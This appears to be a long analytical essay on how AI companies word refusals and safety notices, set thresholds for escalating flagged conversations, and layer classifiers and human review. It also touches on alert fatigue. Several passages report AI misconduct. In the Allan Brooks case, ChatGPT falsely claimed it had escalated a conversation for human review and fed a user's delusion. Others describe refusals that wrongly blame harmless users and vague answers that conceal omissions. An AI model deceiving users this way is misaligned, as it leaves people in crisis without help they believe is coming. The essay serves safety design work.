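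Zheng and colleagues write that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with harmless ones. Their regression can't separate these effects, because the motive and the type of answer together determine which half of the experiment a rating comes from. But after bare refusals, people with harmless motives, who were wrongly refused, were less satisfied on average than people with malicious ones (about 1.7 versus 2.4 out of 7).

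User satisfaction is a poor measure of how much good a refusal does. Participants playing a malicious role rated full answers about 5.4 for satisfaction and considered them more ethically appropriate than bare refusals. These ratings are not as shocking as they seem, because the questions included how vaccines work and how a balanced diet benefits people, and honest answers to those would help a malicious person very little. But a company that chose its wording by user ratings alone would end up answering requests instead of refusing them.

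The mild questions also limit what the experiment can show about harm. Participants had no camping trip to prepare for, so they never had to use the answer. Someone who needed to light a fire would find out later that the instructions were missing.

### Whether a vague answer is honest

The partial answers in this experiment did not mention that anything was missing. Zheng and colleagues define them as answers that appear cooperative but are "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and told the model that wrote them not to state any limits. Participants still rated these answers as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason, but they could only judge how open the answers seemed because they couldn't see what the model had left out.

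There is a case for having a model answer vaguely instead of saying exactly which detail it withheld. Every answer leaves something out, and people often soften a refusal by talking around the subject. If a shopkeeper didn't want to explain how to pick a particular lock and talked about locks in general, few people would call that lying. A vague answer also gives an attacker less useful information than naming the missing detail would.

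But a customer can usually tell when a shopkeeper is being evasive, and can go elsewhere, while the user of an assistant is likely to assume that it has given its best answer. The nurse in the earlier example, who got general advice instead of a maximum dose, may conclude that no clear limit exists. The omission then gives her a false belief about something that matters, which is hard to call honest. Like a hidden safeguard, it also keeps her from working around the gap or reporting it.

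The model could give the same general information and add, "I've left out the quantities." The experiment didn't test an answer like this. The closest response it tested was redirection, which openly declined and then offered something related, and it scored much worse than the partial answer that didn't mention the omission. Part of the partial answer's advantage may therefore come from concealment, and an open version would probably score lower. The lower score is worth accepting wherever the missing detail could affect what the user does next, and the same applies to safe completion.

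Zheng and colleagues also found that nine language models seldom gave partial answers on their own. Several reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, ranked partial answers last. A company that wants its model to give partial answers will probably have to train it to.

### Reasons that blame the user

Some reasons for refusing are insulting when the request was flagged by mistake. Li and colleagues collected 3,200 responses from 16 models to 200 harmful requests in 14 categories, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. The models declined 77% of the time. The researchers sorted the reasons they gave into four kinds, with help from another model.

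| Reason for declining | Share of refusals |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The model's rules do not allow it | 6% |
| The model is unable to do it | 1% |

Most refusals therefore put the fault in the request and, by implication, in the person who made it. None of them hedged. In the OpenAI and Anthropic models that Li and colleagues compared over time, apologies fell from over 90% of refusals in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% in early 2026. Models more often tried to compensate by being useful, offering to help with something else in 55% of refusals and providing a safer alternative in 39%.

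Moral disapproval may be fitting when someone asks for help with a violent crime. It is harder to justify when the request involves self-harm, because many people who self-harm already feel ashamed and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude. Yet about 40% of refusals in the self-harm category expressed disapproval.

All 200 requests came from sets that a classifier had labelled unsafe, so the study does not cover false alarms. Li and colleagues also analysed the models' words, not users' reactions. But if eleven flags in twelve are wrong, a message that calls the request unethical will be a false accusation eleven times in twelve. "I can't give details about this here" is true whether or not the user intends harm.

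Even an offer of help can imply an accusation. When a user asked for knife-attack instructions, one model declined and encouraged them to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues consider this a disguised judgement because it treats the request as a sign of illness. A novelist researching a scene might take it the same way. The word "if" lets users decide whether the advice applies to them, but they may still wonder why the assistant thought it might.

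People who design refusals may find them less harmful than the people who receive them do. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, asked 32 people who used language models for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), the professionals averaged 4.1 and the users 3.6. The groups were small and most of the examples came from complaints, so the gap may not be reliable. Both groups rated the long-term effects higher than the short-term effects (4.1 against 3.5). People may therefore rate a refusal lower seconds after receiving it than they would later.

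### OpenAI's two notices

OpenAI changed the wording of a safety notice in 2026, along with some of what was behind it. It quotes both versions on a help page for Codex and its developer API. Vaughan recorded a fuller wording of the older version, in which a warning about slower responses followed the first sentence.

| | Older notice | 2026 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" | "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time" |
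| Implication about the user | A record of suspicious behaviour | None |
| Stated consequence | Slower responses | A delay while the check runs |
| Choice offered | None | Retry with a faster but less capable model |

The newer notice describes a step the company is taking, and is equally accurate for harmless and dangerous users. During the delay, an automated system runs a further check. If the answer passes, it continues, and a wrongly flagged user loses only some time. If it fails, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Anyone in a hurry can switch to GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model that doesn't use the extra check, and OpenAI promises that this control will not switch models without telling the user. For a simple question, switching may make the false alarm almost harmless.

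The notice can mislead people about why they are seeing it. After an account sends many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from that account, including ones unrelated to security or biology. A user who asks for help with a spreadsheet would read that "this request" needs a safety check, and might waste time rewording it. The older wording was harsher but more accurate in that situation. A better version might be: "Because of recent security-related requests on your account, we are running an extra check. You don't need to change anything."

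OpenAI has published no comparison of how users react to the two notices, so the argument for the new one relies on reasoning and on experiments with other messages. A later version of the help page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer quotes either notice or mentions the faster model. It still says that a notice does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. This reassurance would help more people if it were in the notice, since many who see one will never open the help page.

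Some users of apps built on OpenAI's models get even less explanation. OpenAI's *Safety checks* suggests that developers show a loading spinner while a check runs. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a flagged request to the API can return the error code "cyber_policy", sometimes partway through an answer. What the user sees then depends on whether the developer has written a message for that code.

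What people do after a final block depends partly on the options in the message. OpenAI advises them to narrow the request, for example by asking how to fix a security flaw without asking how to exploit it. This helps legitimate users whose questions were too broad, though attackers can read the advice too. A message with no workable next step may drive people away. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes a block that recommends applying for Trusted Access. The user thought the programme was available only in the United States and asked whether researchers would have to move to other tools. In another thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user asked Codex to show whatever part of its answer was allowed and got the same warning again. These are only two complaints, but both users wanted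 an option that the message did not give them.

### Notes addressed to the model

A company can also respond to a flag by inserting a note that only the model sees, telling it, for example, to watch for signs of distress or to avoid certain details. A false alarm can still harm the user through the model's answer, even though the user sees no warning.

A short statement of the user's motive can change how a model answers. Zheng and colleagues asked nine models the same questions with no stated motive, a harmless one or a malicious one. When the questions looked innocent, the models often answered in full if the motive was harmless and refused in some form if it was malicious. A mistaken note that describes the user as a likely attacker would probably have a similar effect. Fonseca and colleagues' corrective sentence also made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

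A conditional note instructs the model to offer support only if the conversation as a whole suggests danger, and otherwise to carry on as if the note were not there. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the model then acts in 90% of the real cases and 5% of the harmless ones. It offers support to 810 people in danger and about 500 who are fine. The share of recipients who are in danger rises from 8% to 62%, and fewer people in danger miss out than when users had to act themselves. However, the model may make the same mistakes as the detector, and the note might make it too quick to see danger.

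The note should identify the company as its author. Otherwise the model might think the user wrote it and reply to it, which would confuse a user who can't see it. Users should also be able to find out that such notes exist, for the reasons that applied to Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5. Few users will notice a mistaken note, so the company itself has to look for damage by comparing answers with and without the note.

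### Rules for drafting

The evidence supports some of these rules better than others.

1. Write sentences that are true of everyone who will receive them. "We are running a check" passes this test and "your request is harmful" does not. Li and colleagues show how often models choose the second kind of reason, but nobody has yet measured how much it hurts people whose requests were harmless.
2. Attach the warning to the specific item that caused it. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, tags on particular headlines lowered belief in those headlines, while the general warning on its own also lowered belief in true ones.
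3. Give the probability if it is known and low. Information about the chances changed women's preferences about as much as a softer name did in Bell and colleagues' experiment, and van den Bergh and colleagues recommended putting the chance of cancer in the letter about a repeat scan.
4. Phrase an offer of help as a condition that readers can check for themselves, and make it easy to accept. The arithmetic is favourable, but it rests on invented uptake rates, so a company needs to measure its own.
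5. Give as much of the answer as is safe, and mention what is missing. Zheng and colleagues' ratings support the first half of this rule. The second half rests on honesty, and may cost some satisfaction.
6. Explain what will happen next, how long it will take and what the user can do in the meantime. The figures on six-month repeat mammograms suggest that a long, uncertain wait puts people off, and OpenAI's newer notice at least offers a way to avoid the wait.
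7. Test each version on people who have not seen the others, since the thyroid experiment found its clearest differences when people compared several names. Include people whom the detector flagged by mistake, and record what they do next as well as how they rate the message.

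## Matching the response to the level of risk

A company with several possible responses can arrange them by severity, using mild ones when the risk is low and severe ones only when it has stronger evidence. Calling the police is far too severe a response to a dark joke, and even a well-worded message is not enough for someone who has described a plan to kill a neighbour. OpenAI now has graduated responses of this kind for suicide, violence and child abuse. It has described the steps in some detail but has published much less about how they affect the people who receive them.

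### Where each step belongs

Under the earlier rule for moving to a stronger response, each step has its own break-even point, based on the harm and benefit that step adds. In this invented example, the first row is the gentle message from before, and each later row adds a step to the ones above it.

| Step | Benefit added in a real case | Harm added in a harmless one | Worth adding above |
|---|---|---|---|
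| Show a line offering help | 40 | 1 | 2.4% |
| Make the model's answers more careful | 20 | 2 | 9.1% |
| Message a parent or trusted contact | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Call the emergency services | 50 | 450 | 90% |

At 8% precision, the flags in the running example justify adding the line that offers help but fall just short of justifying more careful answers. To go further, the company needs more evidence, which it can get by having a person read the conversation. Human review is not in the table because it doesn't directly help anyone. It is worth doing only if the result could change what happens next.

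A higher score does not always justify a more severe step, because the score measures how likely the danger is, not how serious or immediate it is. Someone who writes about having felt hopeless for years may score higher than someone who types a short goodbye. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people in danger are about to act, and that the detector catches them as often as the others. Then only 9 of its 900 correct flags are urgent. Severe steps therefore need a separate judgement about whether the person has a plan, the means and a time in mind, and the base rate of such cases is far lower.

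AI models may be worst at judging risk at the levels where a graded response requires the finest distinctions. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, found that general-purpose chatbots were systematically miscalibrated at intermediate levels of suicide risk.

### Offering help and changing the answers

When a user seems to be at risk of self-harm, ChatGPT shows local crisis resources and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases it directs them to emergency help, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Many smaller products do less. The review of 11 studies cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never pointed suicidal users to emergency services.

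Researchers have mostly measured whether the help appears, not whether it works. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, a 2026 test, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, found that ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that child psychiatrists thought its answers should contain. But even when a referral appears, it may not help the person who reads it. The phone calls in Ross and colleagues' model have better evidence behind them than a helpline number in a chat, though their 17% reduction in suicide attempts is uncertain.

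*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how models change their answers as risk rises. The study put 30 questions about suicide to several models, 100 times each, after clinicians had sorted the questions by how risky they were to answer. GPT-5 gave a direct answer every time to the questions with very low risk, 62% of the time at medium risk, 34% at high risk and never at very high risk. This is roughly how responses should change as risk rises. GPT-5.1 was less consistent, giving direct answers more often at high risk (79%) than at medium risk (69%).

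The same test included Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by a company that employs four of the paper's six authors. Ash never answered the high-risk questions directly, and it answered the very low-risk ones directly only 5% of the time. Indirect answers can be good, especially from a chatbot built to act like a therapist, but a student who wanted a plain fact usually wouldn't have gotten it.

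On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced similar changes for violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs. ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone, and OpenAI may pause the account after this happens several times. OpenAI did not define the warning signs or say how many chats it expects to end.

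Ending a chat is a bigger step than it looks, because the company learns nothing more from it and an angry person has one less place to calm down. Answering more carefully instead keeps the person talking, so later messages can show whether the danger is growing or was never there.

### Telling a parent or a trusted contact

Parents who link their ChatGPT account to their child's can get an alert when OpenAI's systems and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The alert contains only the information OpenAI thinks the parent needs, and parents cannot read the child's conversations.

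To find out what sets off an alert, testers at Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's account and played teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. They explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating within the first few exchanges, but no parent account received an alert.

OpenAI replied that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Only some of the test accounts had been linked that long, so the delay may explain part of the failure. The delay is itself a serious gap, since a parent might well link the accounts on the evening they start to worry.

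In longer tests lasting several weeks, the testers received four alerts. On one account, they sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need crisis resources. They received two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. On another account, tested after OpenAI launched its teenage version in August, they received two alerts within an hour, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. OpenAI did not repeat either alert, although the worrying conversations continued.

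Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one message is. Four alerts are a small sample, but the explanation fits the lack of alerts on the new accounts. If it is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for months and then mentions suicide for the first time may get no more protection than someone who signed up that day.

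The test was designed to find missed cases, so it does not show how many parents get a false alert, for example because their teenager wrote an English essay about *Romeo and Juliet*. A false alert could frighten a family for an evening, or lead a teenager to stop confiding in anyone.

An alert can also harm a teenager who really is in danger. One character the testers invented lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. For someone in that position, B is negative, and no level of certainty makes the alert worthwhile. Letting people choose who gets the alert largely avoids this problem. In April, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact, but a 13-year-old's alerts go to the parent who linked the account.

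### Human review and the police

According to OpenAI, trained staff review flagged conversations in context. They can dismiss a flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation, and users can appeal a ban. OpenAI informs the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Its criteria are flexible, because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, means and time.

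OpenAI's published steps for users who may harm themselves go no further than directing them to emergency help. But ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that alerting the authorities may be "reasonable" when minors express suicidal intent. The difference between the two policies makes sense if fear of a police visit would keep suicidal people from talking at all, a harm to users nobody flags.

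OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so this is about one referral for every five million users. Such a low rate suggests that OpenAI requires strong evidence, but it could also mean that the detectors miss most people planning violence. If nine in ten referrals were correct, OpenAI still referred about 20 people who posed no threat.

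OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans, and linked to two news reports. In one, which Rijo summarises, authorities in Brazil accused a farmer of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his son and attacking police officers. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and banned from approaching his son. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation.

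The referral may have saved a child's life if it was right, but if it was wrong, an innocent man lost almost two months of freedom. The lawyer's complaint matters either way, because an investigator who reads only the user's messages cannot tell whether the chatbot suggested an idea or whether the user was writing a story with it. The whole conversation should accompany a case every time it is escalated.

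### A warning that comes with a suspension

In November 2026 OpenAI added escalating responses to people who try to find child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes them as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people toward help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the first step is a warning that explains the consequences. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though specialist support stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

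Combining a message with a penalty makes it harder to set the threshold. Suppose a warning alone has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 1, and a suspension adds 5 to the benefit and 10 to the harm. Sending the warning is worthwhile above a risk of 2.4%, adding the suspension is worthwhile above 67%, and the two together are worthwhile above 11/(11 + 45), or about 20%. A company that always sends both must withhold a useful warning from people whose risk is between 2.4% and 20%, and will suspend people between 20% and 67% for whom the warning alone would have been better.

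For an offence this serious, the suspension may add far more than 5, so a single low threshold for both could be right. A first suspension also shows people that the company enforces its rules. But the people flagged by mistake may include survivors of abuse who want to talk about what happened to them, and losing that conversation and being implicitly accused could hurt them more than losing ChatGPT for a day.

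The same announcement included a new image classifier for other companies. According to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026), it gives each image a score to guide human reviewers. In OpenAI's evaluation, it flagged 48% fewer images than the existing tool but found about as many that showed abuse, so its precision was nearly twice as high. At one company that tried it, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags. Such a flag is a good starting point for a reviewer, but if each one had led straight to a report, more than a quarter of the reports would have been wrong.

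### Giving doubtful users the teenage version

Since January 2026, OpenAI has also estimated whether each ChatGPT user is under 18, using signals such as the age of the account, the hours when the person is active and what they talk about. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the system automatically gives the teenage version to anyone it estimates to be under 18 and anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17.

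An adult whom ChatGPT mistakenly treats as a minor can prove their age through Persona, a verification company, which may ask for an identity document or a selfie. OpenAI promises in *Age prediction in ChatGPT* that Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. Once the person has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it.

This appeal works like a second detector because adults can easily pass it and most children cannot. It also limits the harm of a mistake, but only for people willing to use it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many of the affected adults minded the extra click less than being misjudged and having to hand over personal details to correct the mistake. Suppose staying in the teenage version does 10 units of harm to an adult, verification does 2, and 60% of the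 adults wrongly placed there verify. The average harm is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so the appeal removes only about half of the original 10 units.

The harm of mistaking an adult for a teenager also grows whenever OpenAI makes the teenage version stricter. In October the company announced that it would give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing in their chats suggested violence. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that the age system now keeps checking for new signals, so it can move an adult to the teenage version long after they sign up. A threshold that was right in January may be too low by the end of the year, even if nobody has changed the detector.

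The system also misses children. Common Sense Media registered test accounts as adults and used them for many days, and ChatGPT never moved them to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13.

### Checking a flag twice

In the example above, a message to a parent needs 40% precision, but the running example's detector reaches 8%. A two-stage check can raise precision to the required level. A sensitive first detector flags anything that might be dangerous, and a more precise second detector checks only what the first flagged. The percentages in brackets are recall and false-positive rate. For the second stage, they apply only to conversations flagged by the first.

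| | Real cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone (95%, 5%) | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Both stages, separate mistakes (95%, 2%) | 903 | 999 | 47% |
| Both stages, shared mistakes (95%, 20%) | 903 | 9,990 | 8% |
| The running example's single detector (90%, 1%) | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

Stage one raises the odds of danger from 1:999 to about 1:53, and stage two raises them to almost even. Together, the two stages catch as many real cases as the single detector and raise a tenth as many false alarms. Ending every flagged conversation has a net benefit of about −1,098 per million conversations with the single detector and 903 − 999/5, or about 703, with the two-stage check.

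The improvement depends on the detectors making different mistakes. If both have learned to react to the word "kill", a video-game player who sets off the first will often set off the second. In the third row, stage two wrongly confirms 20% of the false alarms it receives, and the result is no better than the single detector. This stage-two detector could still have a 2% false-positive rate on ordinary conversations, so a company that tested it only on those would miss the problem. To find it, the company would have to test stage two on the harmless conversations that stage one flags.

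Stage one should not trigger anything users can see, because its precision of 1.9% is too low to justify even the line offering help.

The company also has to decide how to treat people whom stage two clears. If the two stages make mistakes independently, the cleared conversations include about 48,950 harmless ones and 47 real cases, or roughly one real case in 1,000. That is the same as the base rate, so someone the system flagged and then cleared is no more likely to be a real case than anyone else, and keeping a record of the first flag would only make them look more suspicious.

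### Two layered systems in use

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage check that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula that is applied to Claude's internal activations as it writes and takes almost no compute. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a small language model also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores.

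The researchers ran the system on real Claude traffic for a month without letting it act. The first-stage probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic for a closer look, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. Because the probe escalates requests instead of refusing them, Anthropic could let it flag far more requests than should be refused.

Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first version of its classifiers in 2025. The second stage does not explain most of the improvement since then. Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, with the compute used by the oldest set to 100.

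| Design | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the request and the answer | 100 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both language models | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A single good classifier refused slightly less often than the final system. The two stages mainly reduced the computing power needed, by a factor of about 40. This still benefits users if it makes a careful second reading practical, but adding a stage won't necessarily reduce false alarms. The comparison is rough because the designs protected different models and used different thresholds.

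Cunningham and colleagues also checked whether the detectors made the same mistakes. The probe's scores agreed less with the small language model's than two language models' scores agreed with each other, probably because the probe reads activations instead of text. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. But the researchers measured this on attempted attacks, so it shows that the detectors miss different attacks. It doesn't show whether they also raise different false alarms, which is what matters for harmless users. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language models did.

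In the chatbot app Ash, a sensitive detector looks for signs of suicide or self-harm in what the user writes, and a slower language model checks its flags. If the model confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, and the system monitors the chatbot's answers more closely for up to five turns. The chatbot can also offer help itself, regardless of the detection results.

Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations from users who had agreed to it. Another AI model searched them and marked 800 as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's detectors had caught 456 of these. Psychologists read the remaining 344 and confirmed that the detectors had missed 80 cases. The chatbot had still given crisis resources in 77 of the 80. It gave none in the other three, which were all about self-harm.

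Even if all 456 were real, the detectors caught only about 85% of the real cases the search turned up. With the chatbot's own judgement added, 99.4% got some kind of help. The true figures may be lower, because the psychologists saw only conversations that the search or the detectors had flagged. The audit doesn't report how often banners appeared by mistake, although Stamatis and colleagues mention that one may appear when someone mentions past suicidal thoughts.

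In Anthropic's system, the second stage can stop a request only if the first stage found it suspicious, whereas in Ash either the detectors or the chatbot can offer help. Requiring both layers to agree prevents some false alarms but also misses some real cases that would be caught if either layer could act alone. A system with graduated responses can use both arrangements, letting either layer trigger a mild step but requiring both for a severe one.

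If either of the two detectors in the earlier table could trigger the line offering help on its own, and their mistakes were independent, they would catch 99.75% of real cases. But they would also flag about 69,000 harmless conversations in every million. Only 1.4% of the flagged conversations would be real cases, which is too few to justify even a step this mild.

### How ladders fail

When repeated mild responses trigger a severe one, the response can escalate without any new evidence of danger. Under OpenAI's October policy, one ended chat is a nuisance, but several can lead to a paused account. This escalation makes sense only if each ended chat is further evidence of danger.

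A second flag on the same user is weaker evidence if the detector tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the detector in the running example flags a user once and then checks that user's next conversation. If its mistakes are independent, it flags 810 of the 900 real cases again but only about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so a user with two flags has an 89% chance of being dangerous. But a crime novelist who sets off the detector on Monday will probably set it off again on Tuesday with the next chapter. If 60% of the wrongly flagged users get a second flag, about 5,990 harmless users have two flags, and the chance drops to 12%. A company that suspended users after two flags because it trusted the 89% figure would suspend about seven harmless people for every dangerous one.

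Apple's plan to require 30 matching photos had the same weakness. A company can reduce this weakness by counting all flags about one novel or school project as a single flag, and by having someone read the conversations before the total leads to a suspension.

Patterns over time can be important evidence. OpenAI notes that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations. Someone who complains about a colleague, then asks what time the colleague leaves work, and then asks about weapons reveals something new each time, while a novelist's tenth murder scene adds no new evidence.

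Human reviewers can make mistakes by trusting the flag too much. Suppose they read the 1,902 conversations that pass the two-stage check and call the emergency services whenever they agree with it, and assume for simplicity that every real case is urgent. Careful reviewers might confirm 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms, which gives 812 justified calls and 50 mistaken ones, a precision of 94%. Reviewers who assume the software is probably right might confirm 98% of the real cases and 40% of the false alarms. They would make 72 more justified calls and 350 more mistaken ones, reducing precision to 69%, well below the 90% that such a call needs. Reviewers are more likely to judge for themselves if they read the conversation before they see its score.

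A mild step can also delay a severe one in an urgent case. A system that waits for a history of worrying chats before alerting a parent does worst when a child gives only one warning before coming to harm. The alert that reached Common Sense Media's testers after three days would have come too late for a parent whose child was in danger that night.

Some users wrongly believe that their case has been escalated. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses the conversations of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had convinced over several weeks that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it, ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which it has no way to do. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. OpenAI's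 own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in those conversations, so the problem was detectable. A person in crisis who thinks that help is coming may stop looking for it elsewhere.

### When to skip steps

If the first message describes a plan, the means and a time, the company should offer help and send the conversation to a reviewer at once, instead of waiting to see whether the offer works. The reviewer can read the conversation while the user decides whether to call a helpline. Common Sense Media reports that some AI mental health apps for teenagers phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure. Responding that quickly is harder for ChatGPT because it has so many users, but urgent cases are a small fraction of its flags.

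Some steps are wrong for particular people. If a teenager has described a parent as violent, the company should look for another adult or a child-protection service instead of messaging that parent. A warning can backfire with someone planning an attack, because they may delete their account and carry on somewhere else. When the threat is credible and imminent, it may be better for a reviewer to decide whether to call the police before the user sees anything. That reason for delay doesn't apply to a suicidal user, because the aim is for them to see the offer of help.

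A step can also be useless for everyone. In the table at the start, more careful answers add 20 to the benefit and 2 to the harm. If a study found that they added only 2 to the benefit, they would break even at 50%. Messaging a parent or trusted contact is already worthwhile at 40%, so the company should drop more careful answers from the ladder and keep the steps on either side.

Skipping steps should save time without removing checks. Someone still has to read the conversation before the police get involved, even if they have only a few minutes, and they need the power to cancel any response the flag has already triggered. At the school in Maryland, staff saw within two minutes that there was no gun, but the police still came.

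## Checking the system in use and resetting the threshold

A company sets its first threshold using estimates of B, H and the detector's error rates, and any of these can change after launch. B also depends partly on the threshold itself, because a lower threshold means more messages, and people pay less attention to a message they see often.

### Why people stop reading warnings

Habituation means that people react less to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. Doctors use the term "alert fatigue" when hospital staff ignore alerts because they get too many.

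Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, but this proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a better test, in which a research firm paid 1,053 testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

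The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have been tired by the fiftieth request. Even so, a warning that loses 70% of its effect within one session is a serious problem. Anthropic now uses an automatic check by default to approve or block commands. The check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands regardless of session length, but Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for that test.

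*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations for alert fatigue. Doctors may get too many alerts to sort the useful from the useless, or they may respond less to each alert as it becomes familiar. The data covered 112 American primary-care clinicians and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

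Six newly introduced reminders showed no steady decline over the following months, so familiarity alone doesn't seem to explain the problem. However, monthly averages would miss a decline within a single day, like the one in the Claude Code test. These findings come from comparing clinicians rather than from an experiment, but they suggest that removing repeated alerts would help more than redesigning an old alert to look new.

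When fatigue gets bad enough, people switch the warnings off. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff in some hospitals disabled or avoided the alarms, which reduces B to zero even in real emergencies.

### A pop-up compared with an icon

A less intrusive alert should cause less fatigue, but people may overlook it. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested this in neurology clinics at an American medical centre. A model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. In the 596 of 7,732 visits where the estimate was at least 2%, the system showed the clinician, at random, either an icon in the patient's record or the same icon plus a pop-up that interrupted their work.

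| | Pop-up and icon | Icon alone |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 42% | 4% |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 22% | 4% |

A year earlier, when the same clinics had neither alert, clinicians documented an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar scores. The icon may therefore have had no benefit, though this comparison was not randomised.

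If the benefit depends on how many patients get an assessment, the icon has about a tenth of the pop-up's benefit. It justifies a lower threshold only if it also does less than a tenth of the harm. For patients, the harm of unnecessary assessments falls with the number of assessments, so the icon's advantage comes from not interrupting the clinician.

The trial could not show whether the assessments prevented any suicide attempts, because the records contained no attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group during the next 30 days. That is surprising, because the average predicted risk was just over 3%, which implies that about 19 of the 561 patients would attempt suicide. By the rule of thumb for events that never occur in a trial, the true rate was probably below 3/561, or about 0.5%. Either other hospitals treated attempts that these records missed, or the predictions were much too high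 for these clinics.

### How a lower threshold can undo its own justification

The gentle message in the earlier example breaks even at 2.4%. Suppose the company lowers its threshold and people see the message so often that half of those in danger who would have acted on it now ignore it. B falls from 40 to 20 and H stays at 1, so the break-even point rises to 1/21, or 4.8%. A threshold based on the old 2.4% is now too low.

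The loss also affects people the system was already flagging. Moving from the higher threshold in the running example to the original one raises the number of real cases flagged from 750 to 900. If the extra messages reduce B by one-sixth, from 40 to 33.3, then 900 × 33.3 is no more than 750 × 40, and the whole gain is lost even before counting the 6,993 extra false alarms.

The number of messages each person sees matters, not the total. The system in the running example flags about one conversation in 92, so a typical user would rarely see the message, while a crime novelist might see it every day. The company should look at the users who get the most messages, and stop repeating a message to someone unless the new conversation adds evidence of danger.

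### Finding false alarms among the flags

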